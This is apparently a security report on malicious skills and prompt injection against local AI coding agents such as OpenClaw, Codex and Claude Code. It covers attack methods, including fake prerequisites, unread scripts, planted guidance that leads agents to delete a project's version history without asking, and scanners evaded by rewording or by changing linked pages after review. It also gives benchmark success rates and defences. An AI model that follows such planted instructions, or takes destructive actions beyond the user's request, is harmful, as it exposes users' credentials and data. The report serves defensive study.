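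Attacks succeeded more often when the harmful part was in a separate script that the skill told the agent to run. For ambiguous instructions, the success rate was 71.8% with a script and 53.8% with plain text. For plainly harmful instructions, it was 62.8% with a script and 53.7% with plain text. In many cases the agent ran the script without reading it first. Most ClawHavoc and Paperclip skills had the same structure, with a short, ordinary-looking instruction in the text and the malware elsewhere.

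Schmotz and colleagues didn't tune their instructions to any particular model, and they warn that a real attacker might do much better. A later attack called POISE supports this. *SkillSecurer* (2026), a paper on detecting malicious skills, reports that POISE had an 89% success rate against Codex with GPT-5.2 on 25 of the benchmark's tasks. GPT-5.2 had been among the more resistant models in the original test, where the plainly harmful instructions succeeded against it 18.3% of the time. The 25 tasks are a different selection, so the difference between the two figures isn't an exact measure of the gain.

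### OpenClaw with five different models

Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, tested OpenClaw itself and two variants of it, each running in a container. Many other benchmarks use a simplified program that imitates an agent. The researchers planted fake credentials on the test machine, then used a program to search for them in nine places where they could leak, such as the agent's replies, outgoing messages and logs. The results therefore don't depend on another model's judgment.

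Of the 406 tasks, 100 involved a malicious skill. Another 100 involved instructions planted in a file, email or document that the user asked the agent to read. With the standard OpenClaw, the attacks succeeded at these rates:

| Model | Malicious skill | Planted text in a document |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | 77% | 61% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 73% | 65% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 69% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67% | 58% |
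| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54% | 17% |

Opus 4.6 did far better than the other models with documents, but malicious skills still succeeded against it more than half the time. Part of the gap between documents and skills comes from one of the five kinds of skill task, in which the skill contains a plugin whose code runs inside OpenClaw without the model's involvement. This attack succeeded every time with every model. If the five kinds are equally large, Opus 4.6 failed 34 of the other 80 tasks, or 42.5%, which is still two and a half times its failure rate for documents.

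In another kind of task, the user asks the agent to run a helper script that comes with the skill, and the script secretly collects credentials. On one of the OpenClaw variants, Opus 4.6 ran the malicious code in 16 of 20 such tasks and GPT-5.4 in eight. Niu and colleagues think Opus did worse here because it is better at following the user's instructions. This would also explain why Claude obeyed a pasted prompt 24 times out of 25 in Anthropic's internal exercise.

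A variant called SeClaw, which adds a sandbox, audits and other protections, cut the average rate for skill attacks from 68.0% to 24.8%. Much of the improvement came from not loading plugins from skills, so its users lose that feature.

The instructions can also work indirectly. Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Trojan's Whisper*, wrote 26 skills for OpenClaw that add a guidance file when the agent starts. The file describes a harmful practice as normal maintenance rather than ordering it, for instance by listing a project's version history among the files that developers routinely clear out. When the user later makes a vague request, such as to free some disk space, the agent deletes the history. In tests with 52 such requests, the attack's success rate ranged from 16.0% to 64.2% across six models, and the agent usually acted without asking the user. The paper's introduction instead gives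 78 requests and a maximum of 89%, so the range is approximate.

### Project files and software documentation

Some of the highest rates come from files that coding agents treat as guidance. Codex followed such a file in more than 90% of Forever's Downloads-folder tests. Help Net Security reports that Claude Code followed a different file about half the time, and that in about a fifth of tests the researchers could also run their own code within the same session. The two agents' rates aren't a fair comparison because the files contained different instructions.

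The Pandex test of llms.txt files, in which harmless packages under unclaimed names reported back from real companies, measured something slightly different. Schneier (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*, quotes a description of the scan. It covered 6,214 live domains of defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms, and 120 sites had a file that pointed to at least one unregistered package or domain. Each installed package reported which program had started the installation, which is how Pandex could identify the agents. (Schneier's source counts 8,265 files where Tom's Hardware has 8,565, so one of them probably contains a typing error.)

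The reports from real companies don't include a rate because nobody knows how many agents read the files and installed nothing. To measure one, Pandex ran trials in which it asked agents to build a small program using all of a vendor's documentation. The prompts didn't mention llms.txt. OpenAI's Luna and Sol models, from the GPT-5 series, ran the planted package at least 90% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8, set to medium effort, ran it 30% of the time.

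The vendor wasn't trying to deceive the agent when it wrote those files. The danger comes later, when someone else claims the package name, so Alon Hertz, one of the researchers, distinguishes the problem from prompt injection. The agent did what the user had asked, but it didn't check whether the package belonged to the vendor. Training a model to spot hostile text wouldn't teach it to make this check, which would also defeat most fake prerequisites.

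Tom's Hardware interprets the results as a sign that more autonomous models are more at risk. Three models are too few to show this, especially since Opus 4.8 is a capable and autonomous model.

### Ranking instructions by source

The main ways developers make agents follow fewer lures are training the model to rank instructions by source, training it on attacks, screening its input with a classifier, and adding warnings to its instructions.

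Ranking, which OpenAI calls the instruction hierarchy, means training a model to give the developer's and the user's instructions priority over outside text. Related methods train the model to ignore every instruction in that text.

This works less well for skills. Schmotz and colleagues point out that a skill file consists entirely of instructions the agent is supposed to follow. Rejecting them all would make the skill useless, so the model has to decide which ones are harmful. The results for Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw fit this explanation, since it was much better at resisting lures in documents than in skills. They don't prove it, because the two sets of tasks also differed in other ways.

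### Training on attacks

In adversarial training, developers attack their own model with an automated tool, keep the attacks that work and retrain the model to resist them. More attacks don't necessarily make a better defence. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands* (2026) describes how researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH in Stockholm compared two attack tools on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. PISmith found 7,132 working attacks and RL-Hammer found 4,282. The team retrained one copy of the model on each collection, then tested both copies with three attack methods that weren't used in training either one.

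The copy trained on the larger collection did worse in three of the four setups the researchers tried. At its weakest, it followed the attacker in 19 of 40 tasks (47.5%), compared with 11 (27.5%) for the other copy. Forty tasks is a small test, and the researchers had picked ones in which simple attacks already worked on the original model. They think the larger collection was less effective because the tools find one trick that works and reword it thousands of times, so the model learns to resist that trick and little else.

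A training system called PIPETTE rewards its attack tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check, before each action, whether the action serves the user's request. After this training, ready-made attacks on AgentDojo, a public set of everyday agent tasks, worked less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who could rewrite their text around 250 times still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 hard tasks. The added caution did not make the agent less useful in this test, as the hardened Qwen3-4B finished 64.95% of normal tasks, compared with 61.86% for the original.

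Checking each action against the user's request probably helps less with a fake prerequisite, which looks like part of that request.

### Classifiers

A classifier is a separate model or program that examines text before the agent reads it or acts on it. It can block text aggressively without making the agent more cautious, but if it discards a whole document because of one suspicious line, the agent loses information it needs. In one comparison in the Qwen3-4B tests, a classifier called PromptGuard blocked slightly more attacks than PIPETTE, but the agent finished only 16.19% of the users' tasks.

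Niu and colleagues found that SeClaw's guard model, which is supposed to clean incoming text, lowered attack success by only six percentage points on the tasks it was meant for. Anthropic's safeguards did better in one of the company's hardest tests, lowering the attack success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%, according to VentureBeat.

*SkillGate* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) presents a classifier designed specifically for skills. The classifier searches a file for 530 suspicious patterns and sends any matching passages to a language model for a verdict. If nothing matches, it lets the file through. In a test with 1,650 files, about 150 of them malicious, it caught 76.9% of the malicious files and wrongly flagged 1.13% of the harmless ones. The attackers didn't know about SkillGate. The patterns are public, so an attacker who did know could look for wording that matches none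 of them, and the file would then never reach the language model.

### Warnings in the agent's instructions

The easiest defence is to add a security rule to the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. Schmotz and colleagues tested this against the ambiguous instructions by adding a rule that forbade the action in question. The average attack success rate across three models fell from 46.8% to 26.1%. The rule helped Sonnet 4.5 but made little difference to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

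A company that adds such a rule can reasonably expect to prevent some attacks. But these rules were unusually favourable to the defence, because each one addressed the exact action the attacker wanted. A general warning to be careful with skills gives the model less guidance.

The attacker can also weaken the security rule by tampering with a skill's short description, which the agent's software loads into the system prompt at the start so that the model knows which skills exist. This puts the attacker's text in the same privileged part of the input as the rule. When the attacker controlled one sentence of the description as well, the success rate with the rule in place was 43.7%, nearly as high as with neither the rule nor the tampering.

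Schmotz and colleagues also tested a rule that explicitly allowed the action. Agents should comply in this case, but the average compliance rate was 43.1%, slightly lower than with no rule. Some models, including the Claude models, became more suspicious when told that the action was approved. This suspicion may protect users against attackers who write false approvals, but it is a nuisance for a company that wants an agent to back up files to its own server.

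### Figures for recent models

AI companies report prompt-injection tests in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's abilities and risks. In the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, the success rate of attacks depended heavily on the setting. In a restricted coding environment, attacks never succeeded in 200 attempts, VentureBeat reports. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% after 200 attempts.

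Anthropic also ran coding tests on its later models using adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts the text after each failure. The attacks succeeded at a rate of 0.41% against Claude Fable 5 and 2.09% against Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario, according to Digital Applied (2026), a business consultancy that reviewed the system card. Anthropic also says that Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5, had the best result so far on a prompt-injection benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. The rate for Opus 4.8 is higher than the 0% for the older Opus 4.6, but the tests had probably become harder in between, so figures from different cards don't show a trend.

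OpenAI reported on 7 October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol withstood 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones, according to Cross (2026) in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*. About one in 10,000 direct injections and one in 35 indirect ones therefore succeeded. Local agents mostly face the indirect kind.

On 1 December 2026, Gray Swan opened a public tracker that compares models on the same tests. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers with up to 15 attempts compromised Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5%, the two lowest rates. Anthropic's models had slightly higher rates, and Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had the highest, at 94.3%.

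| Model | Test | Attack success rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding, 200 attempts | 0% | VentureBeat, from Anthropic's card |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, one attempt | 17.8% | VentureBeat, from Anthropic's card |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, 200 attempts | 78.6% | VentureBeat, from Anthropic's card |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Adaptive attacks on coding | 2.09% | Digital Applied, from Anthropic's card |
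| Claude Fable 5 | Adaptive attacks on coding | 0.41% | Digital Applied, from Anthropic's card |
| GPT-6 Sol | Indirect injection | 2.87% | Cross, from OpenAI |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Up to 15 attacks | 2.3% | iAfrica, from Gray Swan |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Up to 15 attacks | 2.5% | iAfrica, from Gray Swan |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Up to 15 attacks | 94.3% | iAfrica, from Gray Swan |

Only rows from the same test can be compared, such as the three from Gray Swan or the two for adaptive attacks on coding. Gray Swan (2026) says it pays for its public evaluations itself and keeps full control over the findings. It also tests models privately for AI companies, so it isn't entirely independent of the firms it ranks, but it publishes the underlying results for others to check.

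PromptArmor, another security company, describes its *FrontierBreach* benchmark as the only known one in which attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon succeeded. Gray Swan's 2.5% figure contradicts this, perhaps because its tracker is newer. Two companies using different methods have now successfully attacked one of the most resistant models.

The choice of model can therefore matter a great deal to OpenClaw users, who can pick from many. A user who switches to an open-weight model for privacy or to save money may be giving up most of the protection that developers have added through training. But the table leaves out skills. Opus 4.6 followed planted documents in 17% of Niu and colleagues' tasks and malicious skills in 54%, and the newer models may well have a similar gap, so their low figures for indirect injection are a poor guide to how they treat a fake prerequisite.

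### What a 1% success rate means

Even a low success rate per encounter can produce a high risk over many encounters. If the encounters are independent, the formula given earlier for installing several skills applies here too. At a 1% success rate, the chance of at least one success in 100 encounters is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The chance is about 95% at GPT-6 Sol's rate of 2.87%, and 34% at the 0.41% rate reported for Fable 5.

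Real attempts aren't independent, and the card for Opus 4.6 shows how much this matters. With a 17.8% chance per attempt, 200 independent attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once. The measured figure was 78.6%, which is about what eight independent attempts would achieve:

$$1 - (1-0.178)^{8} \approx 0.79$$

This is probably because the model resists some scenarios almost every time and fails others easily. Repeating an attack in a scenario the model usually resists gains little, so the formula overstates the danger to someone who keeps meeting the same lure. It can understate the danger from an attacker who learns from each failure, because the success rate rises as the attempts continue.

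The meaning of a published rate also depends on what it counts. If 0.41% is the share of single attempts that succeed, 200 independent attempts on one scenario would succeed at least once about 56% of the time. If it is the share of scenarios in which the attacker succeeded at least once within 200 attempts, the model is far safer.

Criminals who publish a skill don't need to reach any particular victim. If 100,000 agents read the text and 1% follow it, about 1,000 agents run the command, whether or not the cases are independent. Some of those attempts will fail because antivirus software blocks them or the user won't type the password, for example.

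An average rate also hides the differences between texts. A 1% rate on a benchmark could mean that each text works once in 100 tries, or that one text in 100 works nearly every time and the rest never do. Criminals would much prefer the second, because they can test many versions on their own copy of the agent, without any victim noticing, and publish only the one that works. OpenAI's 97.13% and Forever's finding that one file fooled Codex more than 90% of the time both date from October 2026. They are compatible because OpenAI averaged over many attacks, while Forever repeated one that criminals had already chosen.

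## Can registries and scanners stop malicious skills?

If a registry blocks a malicious skill before anyone installs it, no agent has to resist it. Registries now catch some skills that carry known malware. They do worse with lures written in ordinary prose, and a linked web page can change after the check. Malicious skills are also so rare that even an accurate scanner raises mostly false alarms.

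### What the registries check

ClawHub's first defences were simple rules. It sets a minimum age for publishers' GitHub accounts and accepts only certain file types, excluding compiled programs and archives, according to *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026) by the security consultancy Trail of Bits. Trail of Bits thinks the file restrictions block many attacks without limiting what skills can usefully do. A skill with a hidden Windows program, like those of TrojanPony, would violate them. By contrast, the scanners on skills.sh have to handle whatever a Git repository contains.

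After the ClawHavoc campaign, OpenClaw announced in February 2026 that VirusTotal would check every skill on ClawHub. The check has four steps:

1. ClawHub packs the skill into an archive and computes its hash, a fingerprint that changes if any file changes.
2. It looks up the hash in VirusTotal's database and uses the existing verdict if there is one.
3. Otherwise it uploads the archive. Code Insight, a VirusTotal service that runs on Google's Gemini model, reads SKILL.md and the scripts and summarises what the skill does, such as downloading and running outside code.
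4. ClawHub approves skills with a benign verdict, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It repeats the scan daily.

OpenClaw warned at the time that this was "not a silver bullet" and that a carefully worded prompt injection would not appear in a threat database.

ClawHub also built its own reviewer, ClawScan, which began as a Codex agent instructed to look for risks specific to AI agents. In June 2026 OpenClaw added SkillSpector, an NVIDIA scanner that looks for hidden instructions and for differences between a skill's stated purpose and its behaviour. ClawScan now uses a language model to weigh the results of SkillSpector, VirusTotal and a search for dangerous code patterns, and to rate the skill clean, suspicious or malicious. ClawHub also publishes a "Skill Card" that records who published the skill, where it came from and what ClawScan found.

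Three outside companies, Gen, Socket and Snyk, scan the skills on skills.sh. A typical result is Socket's *virustotal-automation* (2026), an audit page showing that a skill passed checks for malicious behaviour, security concerns, hidden code and suspicious patterns. The page identifies the version that Socket audited, so the pass doesn't cover later changes.

### Three scanners that rarely agree

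*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared the scanners on 67,453 skills that were on ClawHub at the end of May. Most of the team work for NVIDIA and the rest for the OpenClaw Foundation, so they were studying their own system. ClawScan rated 206 of the skills malicious, or 0.3%.

| Scanner | Skills flagged | Share of all skills | Flagged among the 206 malicious |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
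| SkillSpector | 32,856 | 48.7% | 14 |
| VirusTotal | 5,225 | 7.7% | 150 |
| Code-pattern search | 4,434 | 6.6% | Not reported |

The three scanners had only 468 flagged skills in common, and a single scanner accounted for 81.9% of the flagged skills. Koc and colleagues see this as a sign that the scanners look for different things. VirusTotal mostly looks for known malware in files, while SkillSpector looks for skills that could do a lot of damage if misused.

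No simple rule for combining the three scanners' results would work. The published counts imply that at least one scanner flagged about 35,600 skills, so blocking them all would remove more than half the registry. If ClawHub blocked only skills that all three flagged, it would miss at least 192 of the 206 malicious ones, because SkillSpector flagged only 14 of them.

Using a model to make the decision avoids this problem but produces many warnings. ClawScan rated 25,504 skills suspicious, or 38% of the registry. Some may resemble the skill on ClawHub's *nvidia-nemoclaw* page, which offers to install OpenClaw in a sandbox. The scan found that the skill needs an NVIDIA key, as such an installer would, but that its registry entry listed no required credentials. The omission could be careless or malicious, and the warning leaves the user to find out which. Users who see such warnings on more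 than a third of skills will probably start to ignore them.

Nobody has published a manual check of these verdicts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made 99.6% of them, and it had access to the scanners' results beforehand. VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206 skills judged malicious, but that overlap may partly reflect the model's reliance on VirusTotal's results.

### Why antivirus engines miss a lure

Antivirus engines mainly recognise malicious files by comparing them with known malware. A skill with a fake prerequisite may contain only a few paragraphs of English and a link to malware hosted elsewhere. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) describes a "Yahoo Finance" skill by hightower6eu, the account behind hundreds of skills in the first ClawHub wave. The archive contained almost no code, and no antivirus engine flagged it, but VirusTotal's Code Insight did because the text required the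 user to download and run an outside program.

In October, VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) reported that 62% of 6,637 malicious skills contained no malicious code and gave their instructions in plain language. The 6,637 came from 35,878 skills that VirusTotal had received, which aren't a random sample, so these figures don't measure how common malicious skills are. *Beyond source code* (Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra, 2026) describes a skill file that instructed the agent to send API keys to an outside server without mentioning it. The file went undetected for almost two months.

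A language model can understand such text, but the text can also mislead it. Trail of Bits wrote a skill that made the computer fetch its software packages from an attacker-controlled server and presented this as company policy. Cisco's skill scanner, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, rated the skill safe. It flagged the unusual server, but mainly because publishing the address might reveal something about the company's network.

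Legitimate skills can look as suspicious as malicious ones. Anthropic's own skills for Office documents include a script that loads a custom library to get around a restriction in some sandboxes, and Trail of Bits finds it hard to imagine a skill doing anything more suspicious. The same scanner treated the explanation as valid there too, this time correctly. Telling the two cases apart would require information from outside the skill, such as who really owns the server.

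### Skills that got through

Unit 42 looked at ClawHub between February and May 2026, when VirusTotal and ClawScan were already screening it, and found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked. Two of them, published on 17 May, posed as assistants for users of the trading site TradingView. Their fake prerequisite sent the agent to a page with a command that installed a Mac stealer called cluw. ClawHub's audit passed one and had no verdict on the other. Unit 42 files them under "ClawHavoc payload", but they shared only their delivery method with ClawHavoc, and the stealer and its server were new.

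This miss is worrying because more than 300 ClawHavoc skills had used the same kind of lure three months earlier, which should make it the easiest kind for a scanner to recognise.

The third skill carried the AMOS installer in a file so large that scanners were likely to skip it. VirusTotal rated it clean. Another company, JFrog, had reported the skill publicly in March, but people could still download it in mid-May.

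The other two didn't install malware, so an antivirus engine would have no reason to flag them. One gave financial advice and always recommended products through links that earned its publisher a commission. The other got agents to pool cryptocurrency, which its operator used to profit from the launch of a new token.

OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts. Unit 42 doesn't say how many skills it examined, so the five don't establish a miss rate. Its study also ended before SkillSpector was added to the process. Unit 42's parent company, Palo Alto Networks, sells Koi's product for checking AI add-ons, so Unit 42 and Koi are no longer independent sources on this subject.

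To test the screening, Trail of Bits wrote four malicious skills and got them past ClawHub's scanners, Cisco's scanner and all three scanners on skills.sh. Three took less than an hour to design and build, and the fourth took a few hours of trial and error. Because the scanners don't change between attempts, an attacker can keep rewriting a skill in private until it passes.

### Content that scanners never see

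Several of these failures happened because the scanner never looked at the malicious part. Trail of Bits found that scanners cut long files short, skip some files and can't interpret certain file types. This is partly because reading every file of every skill with a strong model is expensive, so scanners use cheaper models and give them less to read. ClawHub's ban on compiled files helps, since a registry can refuse whatever its scanner can't read. Trail of Bits contributed a similar strict mode to Cisco's scanner, but the Trail of Bits skill with the false company policy still passes.

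The other gap is content that isn't in the skill when the scanner runs. Niv Hoffman and Or Nevo of AIR, the security company that later found TrojanPony, demonstrated it in June 2026. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) retraces the experiment. Hoffman and Nevo made a skill that designs web pages with Stitch, a Google tool. Its setup section told the agent to follow the online documentation and install whatever that required. The documentation link led to a website controlled by AIR, not Google. AIR kept the page harmless until the skill had passed its checks, then changed it.

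Hoppe points out that the setup instructions would be good practice in a legitimate skill. Only the web address was wrong, so a scanner that looks for malicious text finds nothing.

AIR got the skill into a popular marketplace and promoted it with an Instagram advert. Constantin (2026) reports in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* that every scanner AIR tried, including Cisco's and NVIDIA's, rated it safe. AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts, and collected only the user's email address. AIR, which sells security products, is the only source for the 26,000 figure. Hoppe did find the skill's submission and review on GitHub, and the file was still there in September, so the skill's acceptance is well documented.

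The financial-advice skill that Unit 42 found also relied on content that its publisher could change without touching the skill. It fetched its list of recommended products from the publisher's website each time someone used it. ClawHub's daily scans would not help with changes made only on the website, but they could help with skills like the Paperclip copies, whose own files turned malicious. TechRadar reports that Zenity also found hundreds of empty package names, apparently reserved for later attacks, which contain nothing for a scanner to examine yet.

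### Detectors from research

Researchers have built scanners meant to be more accurate or cheaper to run than existing ones. The cheapest of them, SkillGate, searches a file for suspicious patterns and shows a language model only the matching passages. Yang and colleagues report that 67% of the files in their test were checked without the model, and that the method used 77% fewer tokens than sending the model every file in full. The average check took about 0.8 seconds. SkillGate wrongly flagged 1.13% of the harmless files in the test, compared with 17.4% for SkillScanner and 50.4% for ClawVet, two existing tools.

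SkillLite runs on small models that fit on local hardware, for organisations that don't want to send their files to an outside AI company. Ordinary programs first collect the risky things a skill does. One model then works out from SKILL.md what the skill is supposed to do, and another judges whether the risky behaviour fits that purpose. For instance, network access makes sense in a skill that deploys software, but not in one that formats documents.

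Ou and colleagues measure SkillLite with the F1 score, which combines precision *P*, the share of flagged skills that are malicious, with recall *R*, the share of malicious skills that the scanner flags:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The scanner SkillLite scored 0.905 and 0.966 out of 1 on two benchmarks, but 0.807 on real malicious skills that Liu and colleagues had confirmed by running them. It took 19 to 29 seconds per skill. At 20 seconds each, one computer could check about 4,300 skills a day. ClawHub scans "thousands" of new versions daily, so this speed would be practical for a registry.

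The third detector, from Etteib and colleagues, uses a language model's attention, the numbers that determine how strongly each token influences the model's processing of the others. The idea is that an injected instruction has to attract attention to work. A very small model reads the skill, followed by a prompt that directs it towards instructions. The detector then scores each passage *s* by adding up the attention its tokens receive:

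$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_{i \in s} \frac{1}{|L||H||Q|} \sum_{l,h,q} a^{l,h}_{q,i}$$

Here *a* is the attention that token *q* of the prompt pays to token *i* of the skill, averaged over the chosen layers *L*, attention heads *H* and prompt tokens *Q*. Only the highest-scoring passages go to a stronger model for a verdict.

In the laboratory test, the method ranked the malicious passage among the top ten in 20 of the 21 malicious skills (95%). It ranked that passage first in only 19%, because a skill is full of instructions that all attract attention. The method found about as many malicious skills as a strong model reading every skill in full, and gave that model 2.8 times fewer tokens to read. It also found many that SkillSpector and Cisco's scanner had missed.

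SkillGate and the attention method save money by skipping most of the text. Commercial scanners also skip text and miss malicious content as a result. An attacker who knows how a detector chooses passages could try to keep it from choosing the malicious one, and neither team tested this.

Running the skill and watching what it does avoids some of this problem. Help Net Security's *Malicious AI agent skills can slip past the scanners* (2026) reports that researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology disguised 1,613 real malicious skills without changing what they did. One type of disguise got past every scanner they tried more than 90% of the time. The team then built SkillDetonate, which runs a skill in a sandbox, marks any sensitive data it reads and checks whether that data leaves the machine. It caught 97% of attacks in a synthetic test and 87% of real malicious skills,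 with about 2% false alarms, and the disguises made little difference.

Such a test detects only what happens while it runs, so it can miss the delayed code that Liu and colleagues found in many skills. AIR's web page would also have been harmless on the day of the test.

### Why most alarms are false

A scanner's accuracy on a benchmark doesn't show how far to trust its alarms on a registry, because a much larger share of the skills in benchmarks are malicious. About 9% of the files in SkillGate's test were malicious. On a large registry the share is closer to 0.3%, based on both ClawScan's verdicts and ESET's count.

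Suppose a scanner catches 95% of malicious skills and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In a registry of 100,000 skills, 300 are malicious, and the scanner catches 285 of them. It also flags 997 of the 99,700 harmless skills. That makes 1,282 alarms, of which only 285, or 22%, are right. In general, if a share *p* of skills is malicious, and the scanner catches a share *c* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, the share of alarms that are right is

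$$\frac{pc}{pc + (1-p)f}$$

The table applies this formula to the detectors at a rate of 0.3%. The figures for the last two are based on the generous assumption that they catch every malicious skill.

| Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Example above | 95% | 1% | 22% |
| SkillGate | 76.9% | 1.13% | 17% |
| SkillDetonate | 97% | 2% | 13% |
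| SkillScanner | 100% (assumed) | 17.4% | 1.7% |
| ClawVet | 100% (assumed) | 50.4% | 0.6% |

The example scanner would have done much better on ClawHub in early February, when Koi found that 11.9% of skills were malicious. At that rate, 93% of the scanner's alarms would have been right.

A registry that automatically blocked every flagged skill would therefore mostly block the work of honest developers. This may be why ClawHub uses a "suspicious" category, and why ESET, according to Expert Insights, rated about 25,000 skills suspicious but only 3,000 malicious. If a scanner catches 95% of malicious skills, it can wrongly flag at most about 0.29% of harmless ones for at least half of its flags to be correct.

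Etteib and colleagues got close to that by setting a strict threshold. They report a precision of 83%, but this seems to leave out the unclear cases and the tools for security testing. Of everything the detector flagged, 36% was confirmed malicious. Strict thresholds also miss more attacks, and nobody knows how many malicious skills the detector missed.

False alarms matter less if a person reviews them. At ten minutes per skill, reviewing the 1,282 alarms in the example would take about 214 hours, whereas reading all 100,000 skills would take 78 times as long. Only about one in 6,600 of the skills that pass is malicious, compared with one in 333 before the scan. But this assumes that the attackers didn't test their skills against the scanner first, as Trail of Bits did, so a scanner mostly stops careless attackers.

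### Curated catalogues

Trail of Bits concludes that organisations should stop relying on scanners and choose for themselves which skills their staff can install. It advises against using ClawHub, skills.sh and similar sites for agents with access to anything sensitive. Trail of Bits publishes its own curated collection, Anthropic lets organisations manage the plugins available in Cowork, and NVIDIA has a catalogue of verified skills for its own products.

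If the list of approved skills is short, people can read everything on it. The organisation also avoids having to find rare malicious skills among thousands of harmless ones, because it starts with publishers it knows. But someone has to review the skills, and users have fewer to choose from, so they may install others from elsewhere.

Curation also depends on what the reviewer checks. AIR's skill passed a review on GitHub before it entered the collection. To catch it, a reviewer would have had to check whether the documentation site belonged to Google. NVIDIA's catalogue copies skills from the company's product repositories every day, so an attacker who compromised one of those repositories could get a malicious change into the catalogue within a day, unless something else caught it.

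### Pinned versions and signatures

Pinning means installing one particular version of a skill and staying on it until someone has reviewed the next. VirusTotal recommends pinning and reading the differences between versions. Pinning would have helped anyone who installed the Paperclip copies before 11 July, when they were still clean, but not against AIR's skill, which never changed. To guard against a skill like that, the reviewer would also have to copy the linked documentation into it, so that the agent doesn't read a live page. Pinning also means that users get security fixes late.

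A digital signature shows which publisher released a skill and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the skill is safe. Karli could have validly signed the Paperclip copies, and the signatures would have helped only users who noticed that the publisher wasn't the maker of Paperclip. Signatures are more useful when an attacker breaks into an honest developer's account, as happened in TrojanPony, provided that the attacker can't also steal the signing key. Koc and colleagues describe signing on ClawHub as a proposal that OpenClaw hadn't yet put into practice.

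### Reading the files yourself

VirusTotal's data suggests that the common advice to read a skill before installing it works better than one might expect. Only 90 of the 6,637 malicious skills (1.4%) hid their instructions from a human reader, by putting them after hundreds of blank lines, inside comments that a web page doesn't display, or in invisible characters. A reader can catch most of these by opening the raw file instead of the formatted page and scrolling to the end. The other skills left their instructions visible, though often in language that made them look routine.

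To notice a well-made lure, the reader has to look up every program the skill requires and every site it links to, and check that they belong to the product. This takes a few minutes for a skill with one prerequisite, but few people will do it for ten skills with dozens of files each.

Hoppe advises users to write their own skills. They then don't have to trust a skill written by a stranger, although anything their own skill links to can still change. Writing one's own is realistic for a short skill that describes how a team works, but less so for one that needs expert knowledge.

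### Checking files as the agent uses them

VirusTotal has also experimented with checks inside the agent. It describes two plugins, one for OpenClaw and one for the Hermes agent, that look up files in its database when they arrive on the computer or when the agent writes them. These lookups could catch malware that a skill fetches from a page that changed after review, which no registry check can do.

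Both plugins are experiments, not official products. By default, the Hermes plugin lets the agent carry on if VirusTotal is unreachable, and it doesn't block files. If the user turns blocking on, it blocks only exact copies of files that VirusTotal already lists as malicious. The OpenClaw plugin looks up the hashes of instruction files such as SKILL.md but doesn't upload the files, because they may contain private information. The plugins would probably catch a stealer that many people have already reported, but they would not catch a newly written lure.

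## Does asking the user for approval help?

If a malicious skill gets past the registry and fools the agent, the user may still get a chance to refuse, but people rarely do. In a test that Anthropic paid for, 1,053 people saw an approval prompt for a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% refused it. An automatic reviewer, a second model that judges each command, blocked 89% of the same commands. Neither approval prompts nor automatic reviewers help much when the agent persuades the user to run the command in a separate window.

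### When the agents ask

Of the three best-known local agents, only Codex asks its user for approval by default. Its normal settings let it read files, edit them and run commands inside the project folder without asking. It needs approval to edit files elsewhere or use the network, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* (June 2026 version). Installing a fake prerequisite means downloading something, so it should normally trigger an approval request.

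Claude Code used to ask for approval before most edits, shell commands and network requests. In August 2026 Anthropic began replacing this default with "auto mode", in which a classifier, rather than the user, reviews the actions. By late November, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, auto mode was the default on every plan for people using a recent version in a terminal or the VS Code editor. Users can still choose the old behaviour, now called Manual mode.

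By default, OpenClaw doesn't ask for approval when it runs commands directly on the user's computer. With prompts on, its Mac app shows the full command, the agent, the machine and the working folder, according to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*. Pressing Return alone doesn't approve a command, which prevents some accidental approvals. OpenClaw can also send the prompts to Slack, Telegram or iMessage.

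| Agent | Default | How users switch prompts off |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Classifier reviews actions and prompts return after repeated blocks | "Bypass permissions" mode, which also skips the classifier |
| Codex | User approves actions that leave the sandbox | A "never ask" policy, which keeps the sandbox, or full access, which removes it too |
| OpenClaw | No prompts on the user's own computer | Already off |

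Inside OpenClaw, Codex also runs without approval prompts or a sandbox by default. OpenClaw's stated reason is that nobody may be there to answer. People who installed ClawHavoc's skills with today's default settings would therefore get no approval prompt.

### What a prompt can do

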